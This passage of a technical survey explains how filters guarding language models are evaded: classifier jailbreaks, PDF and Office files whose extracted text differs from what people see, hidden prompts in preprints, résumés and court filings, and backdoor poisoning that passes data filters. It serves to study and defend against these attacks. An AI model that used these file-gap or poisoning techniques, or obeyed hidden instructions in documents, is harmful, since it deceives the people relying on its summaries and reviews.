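When a request arrives in scattered pieces within one conversation, the model has to put them together before it can answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such attacks often became detectable once the model started to respond. This is one reason Anthropic's newer classifiers read the answer together with the question and keep checking as the model writes.

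Testers found four ways to get all the target questions answered under the older design, after an average of 27 hours of work. They found only one way under the first version that read questions and answers together, and it took 100 hours. The older design had received about three times as many attempts, so the number of methods alone doesn't show an improvement.

Hiding an answer from a filter can also make the answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested two such attacks on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Because the loss varied so much, they expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

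### Reading the model's own activations

As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe, such as the first stage of Anthropic's final system, reads these numbers and often just multiplies them by weights and adds up the results, like the spam filters of 2005. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

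Probes reduce both disadvantages. A token's activations depend on all the text before it, so a probe has some access to the whole context. If the model decodes a hidden request, its activations may also reflect the decoded meaning, so a probe can benefit from the model's computation. The theorem about fast filters doesn't cover probes, because it concerns filters without access to the model's internals. But a probe that checks only the input may run too early if the model works out the request while writing its answer. Google's study covered only inputs, while Anthropic's probe also runs as the model writes.

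On about 7,000 recorded attacks, Anthropic's best probe let about 1.4% succeed, which nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different errors, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Since the attacks were recorded, this test doesn't show how well the probe would resist attackers who adapt to it.

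Long texts caused problems for probes too. The table compares several of Google's probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs blocked | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |
| Probe that averages all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe that learns which tokens matter | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
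| The same, trained on long texts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Probe that takes the highest score of any ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Probe that takes the highest scores of single tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack, because a short request hardly affects the average over a million tokens. Training on long texts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. Taking the highest score of any ten neighbouring tokens worked almost as well without such training. Taking the highest single-token scores caught every long attack but blocked most harmless long inputs, because a few high scores among a million tokens were enough to block an input.

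Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Every probe in the table missed at least a third of the rewritten attacks. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) improved probes by adding a short instruction to classify the input, and tested them on collections of prompts absent from their training. Those were all chat messages, so the tests don't show whether the method would help with a supplier's PDF.

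### Worst cases and practical risk

A worst-case proof shows that a successful attack exists, but not how hard it is to find or how often a real attacker would succeed. The attacks that broke deployed filters in 2025 and 2026 did not use time-lock puzzles. UK AISI got past Constitutional Classifiers by sending many variants and noting which the filter blocked, and Nasr and colleagues used automated search and human attackers. For now, ordinary classification errors seem more pressing than the gap in computing power between filters and models, though the gap could matter more if models take on longer tasks while their filters stay small.

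The proofs still give developers a reason to check answers as well as prompts and to use the model's internals. Ball and colleagues also argue that government auditors should have access to a model's weights. A purchasing department that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to weights or activations. It can ask the provider to run a probe, or it can run an open model itself. Otherwise it has to rely on outside filters and on limits on what the model can do.

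## Documents that show people one text and give the model another

A filter outside the model can judge a document only by the version it receives. With PDFs and Office files, that version may differ from the one the model receives, even when the filter is a person. Suppose a buyer in the purchasing department opens a supplier's offer, finds nothing wrong and uploads it to the model for a summary. The buyer has acted as an input filter, but has judged the page on the screen, f(x) in the earlier notation, while the model receives the text that the extractor takes from the file, g(x). Malware evaded virus scanners through the same semantic gap.

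Even a buyer who is an excellent judge of offers will make the same decision about any two files that look the same on screen. According to *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), the risk is greatest when one person inspects a file and another acts on the model's output. A manager who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect that the approved page showed different text.

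### How a file becomes text

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands that place character codes on the page. The font supplies a shape for each code, and a separate table in the font records which letter the code stands for. A viewer draws the shapes, but a text extractor uses the table, so if a shape and its table entry don't match, the page can show an "R" where the extractor returns an "A". An author can also attach replacement text to a passage, a feature meant for accessibility and for copying text.

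*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* explains that searching, copying and accessibility all depend on text stored separately from the drawn page, so neither feature is a fault. The PDF standard doesn't require the two to match, and it was written before people gave PDFs to language models.

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files consist of many linked parts, and their specification is more than 5,000 pages long. An extractor has to choose which parts to include, whether to apply the rules for displaying them, and how to order text laid out in two dimensions. Office programs often make these choices differently.

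An application can avoid extracting text by rendering each page as an image for a model that reads images. Li estimates that extraction is about a hundred times cheaper, and the difference grows with document length. Most applications therefore extract the text.

### A budget of $1,000 or $1,000,000

In Li's main example, a cell in a budget spreadsheet stores the total, 1,000,000. Its number format makes Excel divide the value by 1,000 before displaying it, so the person who approves the budget sees $1,000. Li ran seven spreadsheet extractors on such a cell. Six returned 1,000,000, while Apache Tika applied the format and returned $1,000.

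A model can't easily catch the error by checking the arithmetic. Suppose the budget has two items, which Excel displays as $600 and $400 using the same format. The extractor returns 600,000 and 400,000, which add up to 1,000,000, just as the displayed figures add up to 1,000. In Li's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 made this check, found that the total matched the items and gave the inflated figure.

Accountants use such formats honestly to show large sums in thousands. Li examined 917 real spreadsheets and found that 7% contained a value whose displayed form differed materially from the stored one. In a budget headed "in thousands", a stored 1,000,000 is the correct amount and appears as 1,000. A model that receives the stored value with the heading might interpret the total as a billion, so it needs the displayed number and the heading together to interpret the figure correctly.

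### Twenty-five gaps in PDFs

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* describes a systematic search for such differences in PDFs. The researchers used a machine-readable version of the PDF standard to look for places where a viewer and an extractor could plausibly diverge. They generated 532 groups of test files from these and ran them through open-source PDF programs. In 72 groups, the programs extracted different text from the same file. The researchers merged cases with the same cause and kept those that still looked normal on the page, which left 25 distinct cases. They found no counterpart for 14 of these in earlier work on PDFs and language models.

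| Family | Gaps | How the extracted text differs from the page |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | The file declares letters or passages other than those it draws |
| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains text that a reader can't see |
| Reading order | 3 | All the text is visible, but the extractor returns it in another order |
| Font decoding | 8 | Information about the font is missing or incomplete, so the extractor has to guess |

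They tested the gaps on 16 PDF programs and extraction tools. Each gap worked on at least one of them, and no tool resisted all 25. PDFium, the engine in the Chrome browser, returned misleading text for 22. Adobe Acrobat did best, with 9, partly because it failed to export any text from several of the files.

The researchers then built the gaps into short documents and asked seven commercial services to summarise the documents or answer questions about them. Twelve of the gaps misled Gemini 3, 21 misled GPT-5.4, and between 14 and 17 misled each of the other five services. A gap counted if it misled the service at least once in ten attempts, but most of the successful ones worked at least eight times. In 1,260 control runs on the same documents without the gaps, no service gave the attacker's answer.

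How a service read the file mattered more than which model it used. Three Anthropic models of different sizes were vulnerable to the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's own interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 gaps in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, but 21 succeeded in a document of 120 pages. The service seems to read shorter documents as images and switch to extracted text for long ones, without telling the user. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models on one's own computer, also passed the misleading text to the model, for 16 and 17 of the gaps respectively.

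The same files can reveal which extractor a service uses. A four-page PDF that combined four of the gaps gave a different result with each of the 16 tools. The researchers propose this method for auditors, but an attacker could presumably use it too. Li notes that attacks on reading order are more reliable when the attacker can predict how the extractor behaves.

### Why filters for hidden text and instructions find nothing

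Of the tools in the PDF study, only OpenDataLoader advertised filters against hidden prompts. It removed 3 of the 11 kinds of hidden text, including text shrunk to almost nothing. The Kimi service suppressed most hidden paragraphs, but in most tests where a few hidden characters were attached to a visible code, it still passed them on.

Better rules could catch more hidden text, but some misleading files contain none. One of Li's slides has three text boxes that together read "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning the contractor must cover the client's losses. PowerPoint files don't record a reading order, so each extractor has to choose one. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors Li tested did not follow the visual order on a test slide. An extractor like these can return the contract slide's text as "Client indemnifies Contractor".

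A filter for hidden text finds none because every word is visible on the slide, and a filter for instructions finds only an ordinary contract clause. Even a program that compares the words on the slide with those in the extracted text finds the same three words in both.

A filter has even less to detect when the extractor omits text. Li's pump manual states a maximum pressure of 80 psi in the footer, and several Word extractors skip footers. They return the same text as they would for a manual that states no limit anywhere, so a filter that reads only this text can't tell the two manuals apart.

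Blocking every file that uses these features would stop most ordinary documents. Li examined 2,229 real files from public collections and found speaker notes in 71% of the presentations and footers in 56% of the Word documents. A slide show doesn't display speaker notes, but many extractors include them.

### Ten extractors and eight assistants

Li put a unique marker in each place in an Office file that might hold text, ran ten open-source extractors and noted which markers they returned. In 19 places, at least one extractor returned text that Office doesn't show in its normal view. In another 12, at least one dropped text that Office does show. PowerPoint extractors mostly added text, while Word extractors mostly left text out.

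In October 2026, Li tested five attacks on four chat assistants and four coding agents, which are programs that write and run code to carry out a task. Three of the attacks were the altered number, the swapped contract clause and the missing pressure limit. The fourth was a report with a hidden claim that a company held a security certificate, and the fifth hid the letters "un" in front of the word "authorized". The chat assistants had to summarise each file, and the agents had to do a specific task, such as finding the amount due on an invoice. An attack succeeded if the answer adopted the false version without mentioning any discrepancy.

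| Successes in ten attempts | Hidden claim | Missing limit | Altered number | Swapped clause | Hidden "un" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI (agent) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Codex (agent) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Code (agent) | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
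| Antigravity (agent) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 attempts. Success depended heavily on both the file type and the product. Gemini's web chat had resisted every gap in short PDFs, but all five Office files misled it every time.

The two agents that did best, Claude Code and Antigravity, unpacked the files and inspected their parts instead of relying on a standard extractor. Antigravity sometimes reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. Claude Code did much better than the Claude chat assistant. Li attributes this to how each product reads files, though the different tasks may also have contributed. Li used only a few documents for each attack, so the table shows how consistently each product handled those files, not how often it would fail on others.

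In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of extraction, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the text that Microsoft's markitdown, a popular extractor, had produced from the files. The experiment covered every attack except the swapped clause. The models gave the false answer in all 120 attempts. With text from clean versions of the files, they gave the right answer every time. A better model does not help if the only text it receives is wrong. In Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model, Grok 4.6 resisted all five attacks because it also examined an image of the page.

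### Preprints with instructions to reviewers

A scientist who asks a chatbot to draft a peer review is in the same position as the buyer. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reporters found 17 preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) with hidden instructions, such as giving only a positive review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 by searching the web for typical phrases. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to a detailed outline of which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number is probably higher, because authors can include such text in the version they submit for review and remove it before publishing.

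Some authors defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would make the chatbot do something recognisable that doesn't help the author, whereas all of these instructions were requests for praise.

Conference organisers have since put neutral hidden prompts in papers to catch reviewers who misuse language models. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that such prompts caught hundreds of reviewers at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. This is good evidence that hidden text in papers reaches chatbots and affects the reviews people submit. The practice also caused a false alarm at another conference, NeurIPS, where a reviewer who had converted a PDF to Word saw the hidden prompts and at first rejected the paper because of them.

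It is less clear how much the instructions in the preprints helped their authors. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added one of them to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o to review each paper five times. The reviews still mentioned weaknesses, and GPT-4o also rated the papers highly without the hidden text. In Lin's tests, hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism.

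Larger tests found stronger effects. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) used real review data and found that even simple hidden prompts posed a high risk of manipulation. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, found that instructions near the beginning of a paper consistently had more influence than later ones. These results depend on the model and on what the reviewer asks it for, so an author can't know in advance whether a hidden instruction will work.

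### One résumé in a hundred

The largest count of hidden text in real documents comes from recruitment. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. Their software flagged 2,030, or about 1%, as containing text the applicant had deliberately hidden.

More than 90% of these applicants had hidden only professional content, such as lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. About 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions to a model, based on the shares in the study's two datasets.

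The practice is older than AI screening. Between 2019 and 2023, the software flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés in the longer-running dataset, probably because applicants were trying to influence keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise, and that the rate fell because applicants became more afraid of being caught, but they didn't test either explanation.

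The 1% figure could be too high or too low. When the researchers checked samples by hand, about 14% of the flagged résumés were false positives. They also checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detection methods passed and found no hidden text. They conclude that misses are rare and treat 1% as a lower bound. But finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of the passed résumés, or some 1,800, compared with only about 720 genuine cases that the two methods together found in the same dataset.

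Detectors trained to recognise instructions did badly. In a test with 100 manipulated résumés among 10,000, Meta's Prompt Guard caught 5. Another detector, DataSentinel, caught 87, but fewer than one in a hundred of the résumés it flagged contained hidden text, so it must have flagged more than 8,700 in total. A hidden list of programming languages reads exactly like a visible one, so a filter can't detect it from the extracted text alone.

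Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether hidden text helped anyone get a job. They suggest that invented skills work better than instructions because many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and an instruction may be lost in that step. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites this hypothesis as a finding of the study. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) tested artificial résumés on two models and found that hidden text could improve an applicant's rank, but the advantage shrank as more applicants used it and disappeared when most or all of them did.

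### Hidden text in court filings

On July 24, 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court filed a motion with hidden instructions telling any AI model to agree with him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the text was in white three-point type. The instructions could not have influenced the judge, because the Connecticut courts don't use AI to review filings. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, the judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy.

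The judge discovered the text because the pages had unusual stretches of white space. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) reports that the court warned the plaintiff on July 31, but he continued to hide messages in his filings, including a link to a cartoon. On August 6, the judge withdrew his right to file electronically, so he now has to bring his papers to the clerk's office. The plaintiff said he had been auditing the court's use of AI and that the later messages were a joke.

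The judge cited a Brazilian labour case from May 2026. O Dia's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* (2026) reports that two lawyers hid white text in a petition, telling AI systems to contest it only superficially. The court's AI tool, Galileu, flagged the text and stopped processing it. The Brazilian judge fined the lawyers about 84,000 reais. They dispute the decision and say they wanted to protect their client from errors by the tool, according to Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial*.

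The Connecticut judge could notice the attempt because the hidden text took up space on the page. A number format or a changed reading order takes up no space, so even a careful reader of the printed copy would find nothing. Recorded cases are only those that someone discovered, so they probably overrepresent clumsy attempts.

### Reading the page as an image

Text that exists only in the file can't reach a model that works from an image of the page. Using page images is the strongest protection against the PDF gaps, provided the service does so for every document. Gemini's behaviour at 120 pages is an example of what can happen otherwise. In the PDF study, converting pages to images and recognising their text took more than 20 seconds per document.

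An image also doesn't stop instructions that are visible on the page, or ones that appear only when software shrinks the image. The program that produces the image may not be the one the buyer uses. Li found that one of two common programs for displaying Office files misread the number format in the budget, so a model working from that program's image would still get the wrong total.

### Comparing the two versions

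A service can extract a document's text and compare it with an image of the page. Lin recommends this for journals. Zhang and colleagues built such a checker for résumés, using a model that reads images, and compared it with a cheaper method. The cheaper method uses fixed rules to find text that is tiny, nearly the colour of the background or otherwise invisible, then asks a language model whether the hidden passages look deliberate.

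| Method for résumés | Time per file | Cost per file | Share of flagged résumés with deliberate hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, then a model for suspicious passages | 1.35 seconds | $0.0001 | 86.1% |
| Comparison of page image and extracted text | 24.82 seconds | $0.0134 | 92.7% |

Checking 200,000 résumés would cost about $2,680 with the comparison and about $20 with the rules. The comparison could in principle catch hiding methods that no rule describes, but it flagged fewer résumés overall. It sometimes timed out on unusually long résumés, and the model sometimes marked visible text as missing from the image. HireEZ uses both methods.

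A comparison has to check order as well as words, or it will miss the swapped contract clause. It also needs rules for legitimate differences, such as speaker notes and image descriptions for blind readers.

### Rebuilding the visible text from the file's rules

Li's defence, Prism, works out what Office would display, without opening Office itself. It collects the text and values from a file, removes what the normal view hides, applies the number formats and puts the rest in order. For the budget, it returns 1,000, and for the pump manual, it includes the footer. Prism takes about half a millisecond per document, while markitdown takes 63 milliseconds.

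The specification leaves some details, such as the position of a floating text box, partly to the program that displays the file. In these cases, Prism displays the document with two separate programs, has a model read both images and compares the results. If the results differ, Prism marks the passage as ambiguous. This takes about 12 seconds.

Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations need the slower check. If the purchasing department receives 300 Word offers a week, about 63 need it, and those checks take 13 minutes in total. With 300 presentations, the checks would take about an hour.

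Prism restored the visible content in all five attacks. Li then generated 28 more files with different values, wording and hiding places. The three models gave the false answer all 84 times without Prism and never with it. These files used the same four mechanisms that Prism's fast part was built to handle, so they don't show how well it would work against a new one.

Li also reports some gaps in Prism. Text half a point high got past the fast part, and Li has not yet tested whether the image-reading part would catch it. The fast part doesn't cover chart text or printed headers in Excel, or the contents of PowerPoint slides. When run as a checker beside an existing extractor, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files. To avoid more false alarms, the checker ignores changes in the order of whole lines, which lets some swapped clauses through. Prism doesn't handle PDFs, where the same approach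 would face incomplete fonts that keep an extractor from reliably recovering the text.

### Rejecting ambiguous files

The PDF researchers wrote a scanner that looks for the structures behind their 25 gaps. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per file, but many harmless files have the same structures. It flagged 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers with high confidence because of their fonts. The researchers inspected 30 of these by hand and found them all harmless. Most had been made with the typesetting system TeX. The researchers therefore recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer comparison, not to block them.

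Rejecting files is more practical when the rule targets particular structures. The scanner found replaced text in only 0.46% of a sample of PDFs from the web and 0.02% of the academic papers, so a company could refuse such files without much disruption. Some of them may use the feature to help people with disabilities, however. The company could also ask suppliers to send prices as plain text or CSV, a basic format for tables. Li notes that these formats leave little room for a difference between what the file stores and what a person sees.

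Li's attacks only need to deceive people who don't compare the model's answer with the original file. A buyer who looks up the total in the offer before signing will notice that the summary gives a different one. A pressure limit missing from the summary is harder to notice, because the buyer has nothing to look up and would have to read the whole manual to find it.

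## Where evading a filter falls in today's taxonomies

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues devised their 2006 taxonomy for cases where the filter was the only learning system. Three current schemes also cover language models: a taxonomy from NIST, the ATLAS catalogue from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, and a ranked list of risks from the software security non-profit OWASP.

### NIST: predictive and generative systems

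NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) first divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots. It then sorts attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

For predictive systems, the stages are training, when poisoning happens, and deployment, when evasion happens. The attacker may aim to make the system unavailable, to make it give wrong answers that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), or to extract private information. The capabilities include control of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs to the finished model. Some attackers can only send queries. The taxonomy also classifies poisoning attacks by whether the attacker can choose the labels on the poisoned examples.

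An attacker with full knowledge of the system is "white-box", one with little or none is "black-box", and one in between is "gray-box". Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers who know the defences as white-box. That classification fits Carlini and Wagner's attacks on image detectors, but not UK AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers, which adapted to the filter without inside knowledge.

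NIST defines evasion as an attack that produces "samples whose classification can be changed to an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", possibly through only a tiny change to the input. Its index lists evasion only in the predictive half and prompt injection only in the generative half, under the attacker goals of availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Misuse covers getting around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses. Injection through documents has its own entry under availability, integrity and privacy.

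One of NIST's own examples does not fit this division. To illustrate evasion in text, Vassilev and colleagues describe a forbidden word drawn in typed characters, which gets a chatbot to answer a request it refuses when the word is written plainly. By the logic of the index, an attack on a chatbot belongs in the other half.

NIST's web page for the taxonomy lists no edition newer than March 2025. In a June 2025 note on the page, NIST says it plans a future update to correct an error on the first page of the index.

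### MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of techniques

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes what attackers do, step by step. Its July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which are aims such as gaining access or avoiding detection, and many more techniques for achieving them. Labels show which kinds of system a technique applies to and whether it is feasible, demonstrated or realized. The catalogue changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and that one project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

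ATLAS has no single entry for getting past a filter. "Evade AI Model" covers data that stops a model from correctly identifying the contents, for example in AI-based virus detection, but MITRE labels it for predictive AI only. "LLM Prompt Obfuscation" covers hiding a prompt injection from people, guardrails or other detectors. "LLM Jailbreak" means getting a model to ignore or circumvent its safety training "and/or guardrails", so the same name applies whether the attacker beats the model, the filter or both. Anthropic insisted on the distinction between beating the model and beating the filter in the dispute over Fable 5.

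MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, ATT&CK, had a Defense Evasion tactic. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April release split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic in July. Judging by the names, Stealth covers hiding from a defence and Defense Impairment covers damaging it. For spam filters, adding good words to a message would then count as Stealth, and poisoning SpamBayes as Defense Impairment.

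### OWASP: ten ranked risks

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power to act. Supply chain risks rank fourth and data or model poisoning fifth. The lower half consists of unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and careless handling of a model's output.

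The list covers risks to an application and doesn't sort attacks by stage or by the attacker's knowledge. None of its ten headings mentions evading a guard model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Under that description, getting past a filter is a step towards prompt injection.

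Prompt injection keeps first place in OWASP's LLM Top 10 although OWASP has records of relatively few incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that OWASP attributes the low count mainly to a "defense effect". If filters and other defences are keeping the number down, it is a poor measure of the danger.

OWASP also maps its risks to the NIST and MITRE schemes, so a security team can use all three together.

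### Poisoned documents that pass a data filter

Developers filter training data before using it. Researchers call the removal of suspicious examples data sanitisation. A typical filter scores each example by how far it lies from its nearest neighbours, or by how badly a preliminary model fits it, and drops the outliers.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, wrote the attacker's task as one calculation. Let C be the clean training data. The attacker looks for a set of poisoned examples P that will

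maximise the error of a model trained on C and P together, provided that every example in P passes the filter.

Getting poisoned training data past a filter combines poisoning with evasion. Carlini and Wagner's formula for image detectors also combined an attack on the model with an attack on the filter, but that model was already trained. A poisoner has to work out what a model will learn from the poisoned data. Training a new model for every candidate set takes too long, so Koh, Steinhardt and Liang developed three ways to approximate the result.

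They also placed the poisoned examples close together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter drops any example whose fifth-nearest neighbour is more than 10 units away. It would drop a single strange example 40 units from everything else, but keep six strange examples within 1 unit of each other, because each has the other five as neighbours.

With poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training data, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that did not account for the filters failed against them.

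An attacker could hardly supply 3% of the text that trains a large language model, but may not need to. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In their main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. The number of documents needed barely depended on the size of the model or of its training data.

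Their experiments concerned the number of documents that reach training. A filter before training raises the number an attacker must supply. If it catches 90% of the poisoned documents, the attacker needs about 2,500, and if it catches 99%, about 25,000. These figures assume that the filter's errors are independent. An attacker who finds one kind of document that always passes needs only 250.

This defender has two advantages over the purchasing department. A developer can usually discard harmless web pages without much loss, so the threshold can be strict. The attacker also gets little feedback, because developers don't announce which pages they kept for training. But a developer may not discover a malicious page that the filter missed until long after training, and may have to retrain the model to remove its effects.

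NIST places this attack at the training stage, which is correct for the language model. But the data filter is already finished and in use when it examines the document, so for the filter the document is a deployment-time input, and getting it past the filter is evasion.

### Six cases in three schemes

The first table gives an interpretation of six cases. None of the three organisations sorts attacks by which component erred.

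| Case | Component that errs | Violation | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-word attack on a spam filter | The filter, in judging the words | Integrity of the filter | Which words are common in legitimate mail |
| File that its scanner parses differently | The scanner's parser | Integrity of the scanner | Where the scanner and the destination program disagree |
| Image changed by scaling | The scaling step, which ignores most pixels | Integrity of the label | The scaling method and the final size |
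| Disguised prompt that passes a guard model | The guard, in judging the text | Integrity of the guard, then whatever the model goes on to do | A wording that the guard passes and the model still follows |
| Spreadsheet that its extractor misreads | The extractor, which ignores the number format | Integrity of the answer | How common extractors treat the format |
| Poisoned document that passes a data filter | The data filter, in judging the document | Integrity or availability of the later model | Roughly what the filter considers normal |

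The second table shows where each case falls in the schemes. Vassilev and colleagues themselves classify the early spam attacks as evasion. The other placements are the closest fit to the published definitions, and another reader might choose differently.

| Case | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-word attack | Evasion | Evade AI Model | None |
| File parsed differently | Outside its scope | Masquerading, or Exploitation for Defense Evasion | None |
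| Image changed by scaling | Evasion | Evade AI Model | None, unless the small image contains instructions |
| Disguised prompt | Prompt injection, though evasion also describes what happens to the guard | LLM Prompt Obfuscation with LLM Prompt Injection | Prompt injection |
| Misread spreadsheet | Integrity violation, with no clear attack type | No exact match; Retrieval Content Crafting is close | No clear match; misinformation describes the result |
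| Poisoned document | Data poisoning | Training Data Poisoning | Data and model poisoning |

The three schemes agree most closely on poisoned documents, for which they all have a category with almost the same name. They also record details that matter to a defender, such as whether the attacker tampered with the training data and whether the attacker aimed to steal information or change an answer.

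NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover the file scanner because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that resemble traditional cybersecurity to other schemes. That boundary is reasonable for a taxonomy of machine learning, but many attacks that get a harmful document to a language model exploit ordinary software. ATLAS comes closer to covering them. Its "Masquerading" technique includes tricking people about a file's type, much like a chameleon attack. Its "Corrupt AI Model" technique describes a malicious model file that is deliberately broken so that a scanner can't load it. On the victim's computer, the harmful code inside runs before loading fails. Here the filter and its target read the same file differently, though MITRE defines the technique only for files that contain AI models.

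NIST's scale of attacker knowledge fits some of the cases badly. An attacker who knows exactly how an extractor treats number formats but nothing about the language model would rank near the black-box end, even though the attack requires no other knowledge. The closest match is a gray-box attacker who knows which features the system extracts from its data.

Real attackers may not need much knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered with simple methods, such as cropping, masking and blurring, to evade the detector.

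### Errors of judgement and differences in reading

NIST and MITRE both put the good-word attack and the image-scaling attack in the same category because they define evasion by its result, a wrong label on what the attacker submitted. But the filter in a good-word attack mislabels the text it receives, whereas the classifier in an image-scaling attack correctly labels the scaled image it receives.

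"LLM Prompt Obfuscation" also covers both hiding an instruction and encoding it. Its description includes white text on a white page, which a person approving the page never sees, and Base64 text, which a guard model receives in full but can't interpret.

Dividing evasion into errors of judgement and differences in reading draws on earlier work, but it is an interpretation that goes beyond any of these sources. Ptacek and Newsham described monitors that reconstruct different data than the server does, and Jana and Shmatikov applied the term "semantic gap" to file scanners. The limit on what a filter can compute comes from Ball and colleagues.

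In the notation used earlier, the filter scores its own version of an input, f(x), and the protected system receives g(x). To tell the two kinds of error apart, an engineer can take a harmful input that passed and give the filter the version that the protected system received:

difference in reading: s(f(x)) < t, but s(g(x)) ≥ t

error of judgement: s(f(x)) < t, and s(g(x)) < t

Carmony and colleagues' work on PDFs comes close to this test. The extractor built from Adobe Reader removed roughly seven-eighths of PJScan's misses, so PJScan had missed those files because it read them differently from Reader, and only the rest because it misjudged their code.

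When an input causes both errors, the test detects only the error of judgement, because that error remains after the reading is corrected. The test also can't distinguish a guard that judged badly from one that lacked the computing power to judge at all. To tell them apart, the engineer would have to give the same text to a slower and more capable judge.

The same test works when the filter is a person. Suppose a manager approves a budget that appears on screen as $1,000, but the extractor reads it as 1,000,000. If the manager objects when shown the extractor's figure, the manager's judgement was sound and the problem was that the two versions differed.

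### Whether finer categories change the defence

The two kinds of error need separate names because the same defence does not work for both. If it did, a security manager could rightly say that the attack got through either way and that more names only add paperwork.

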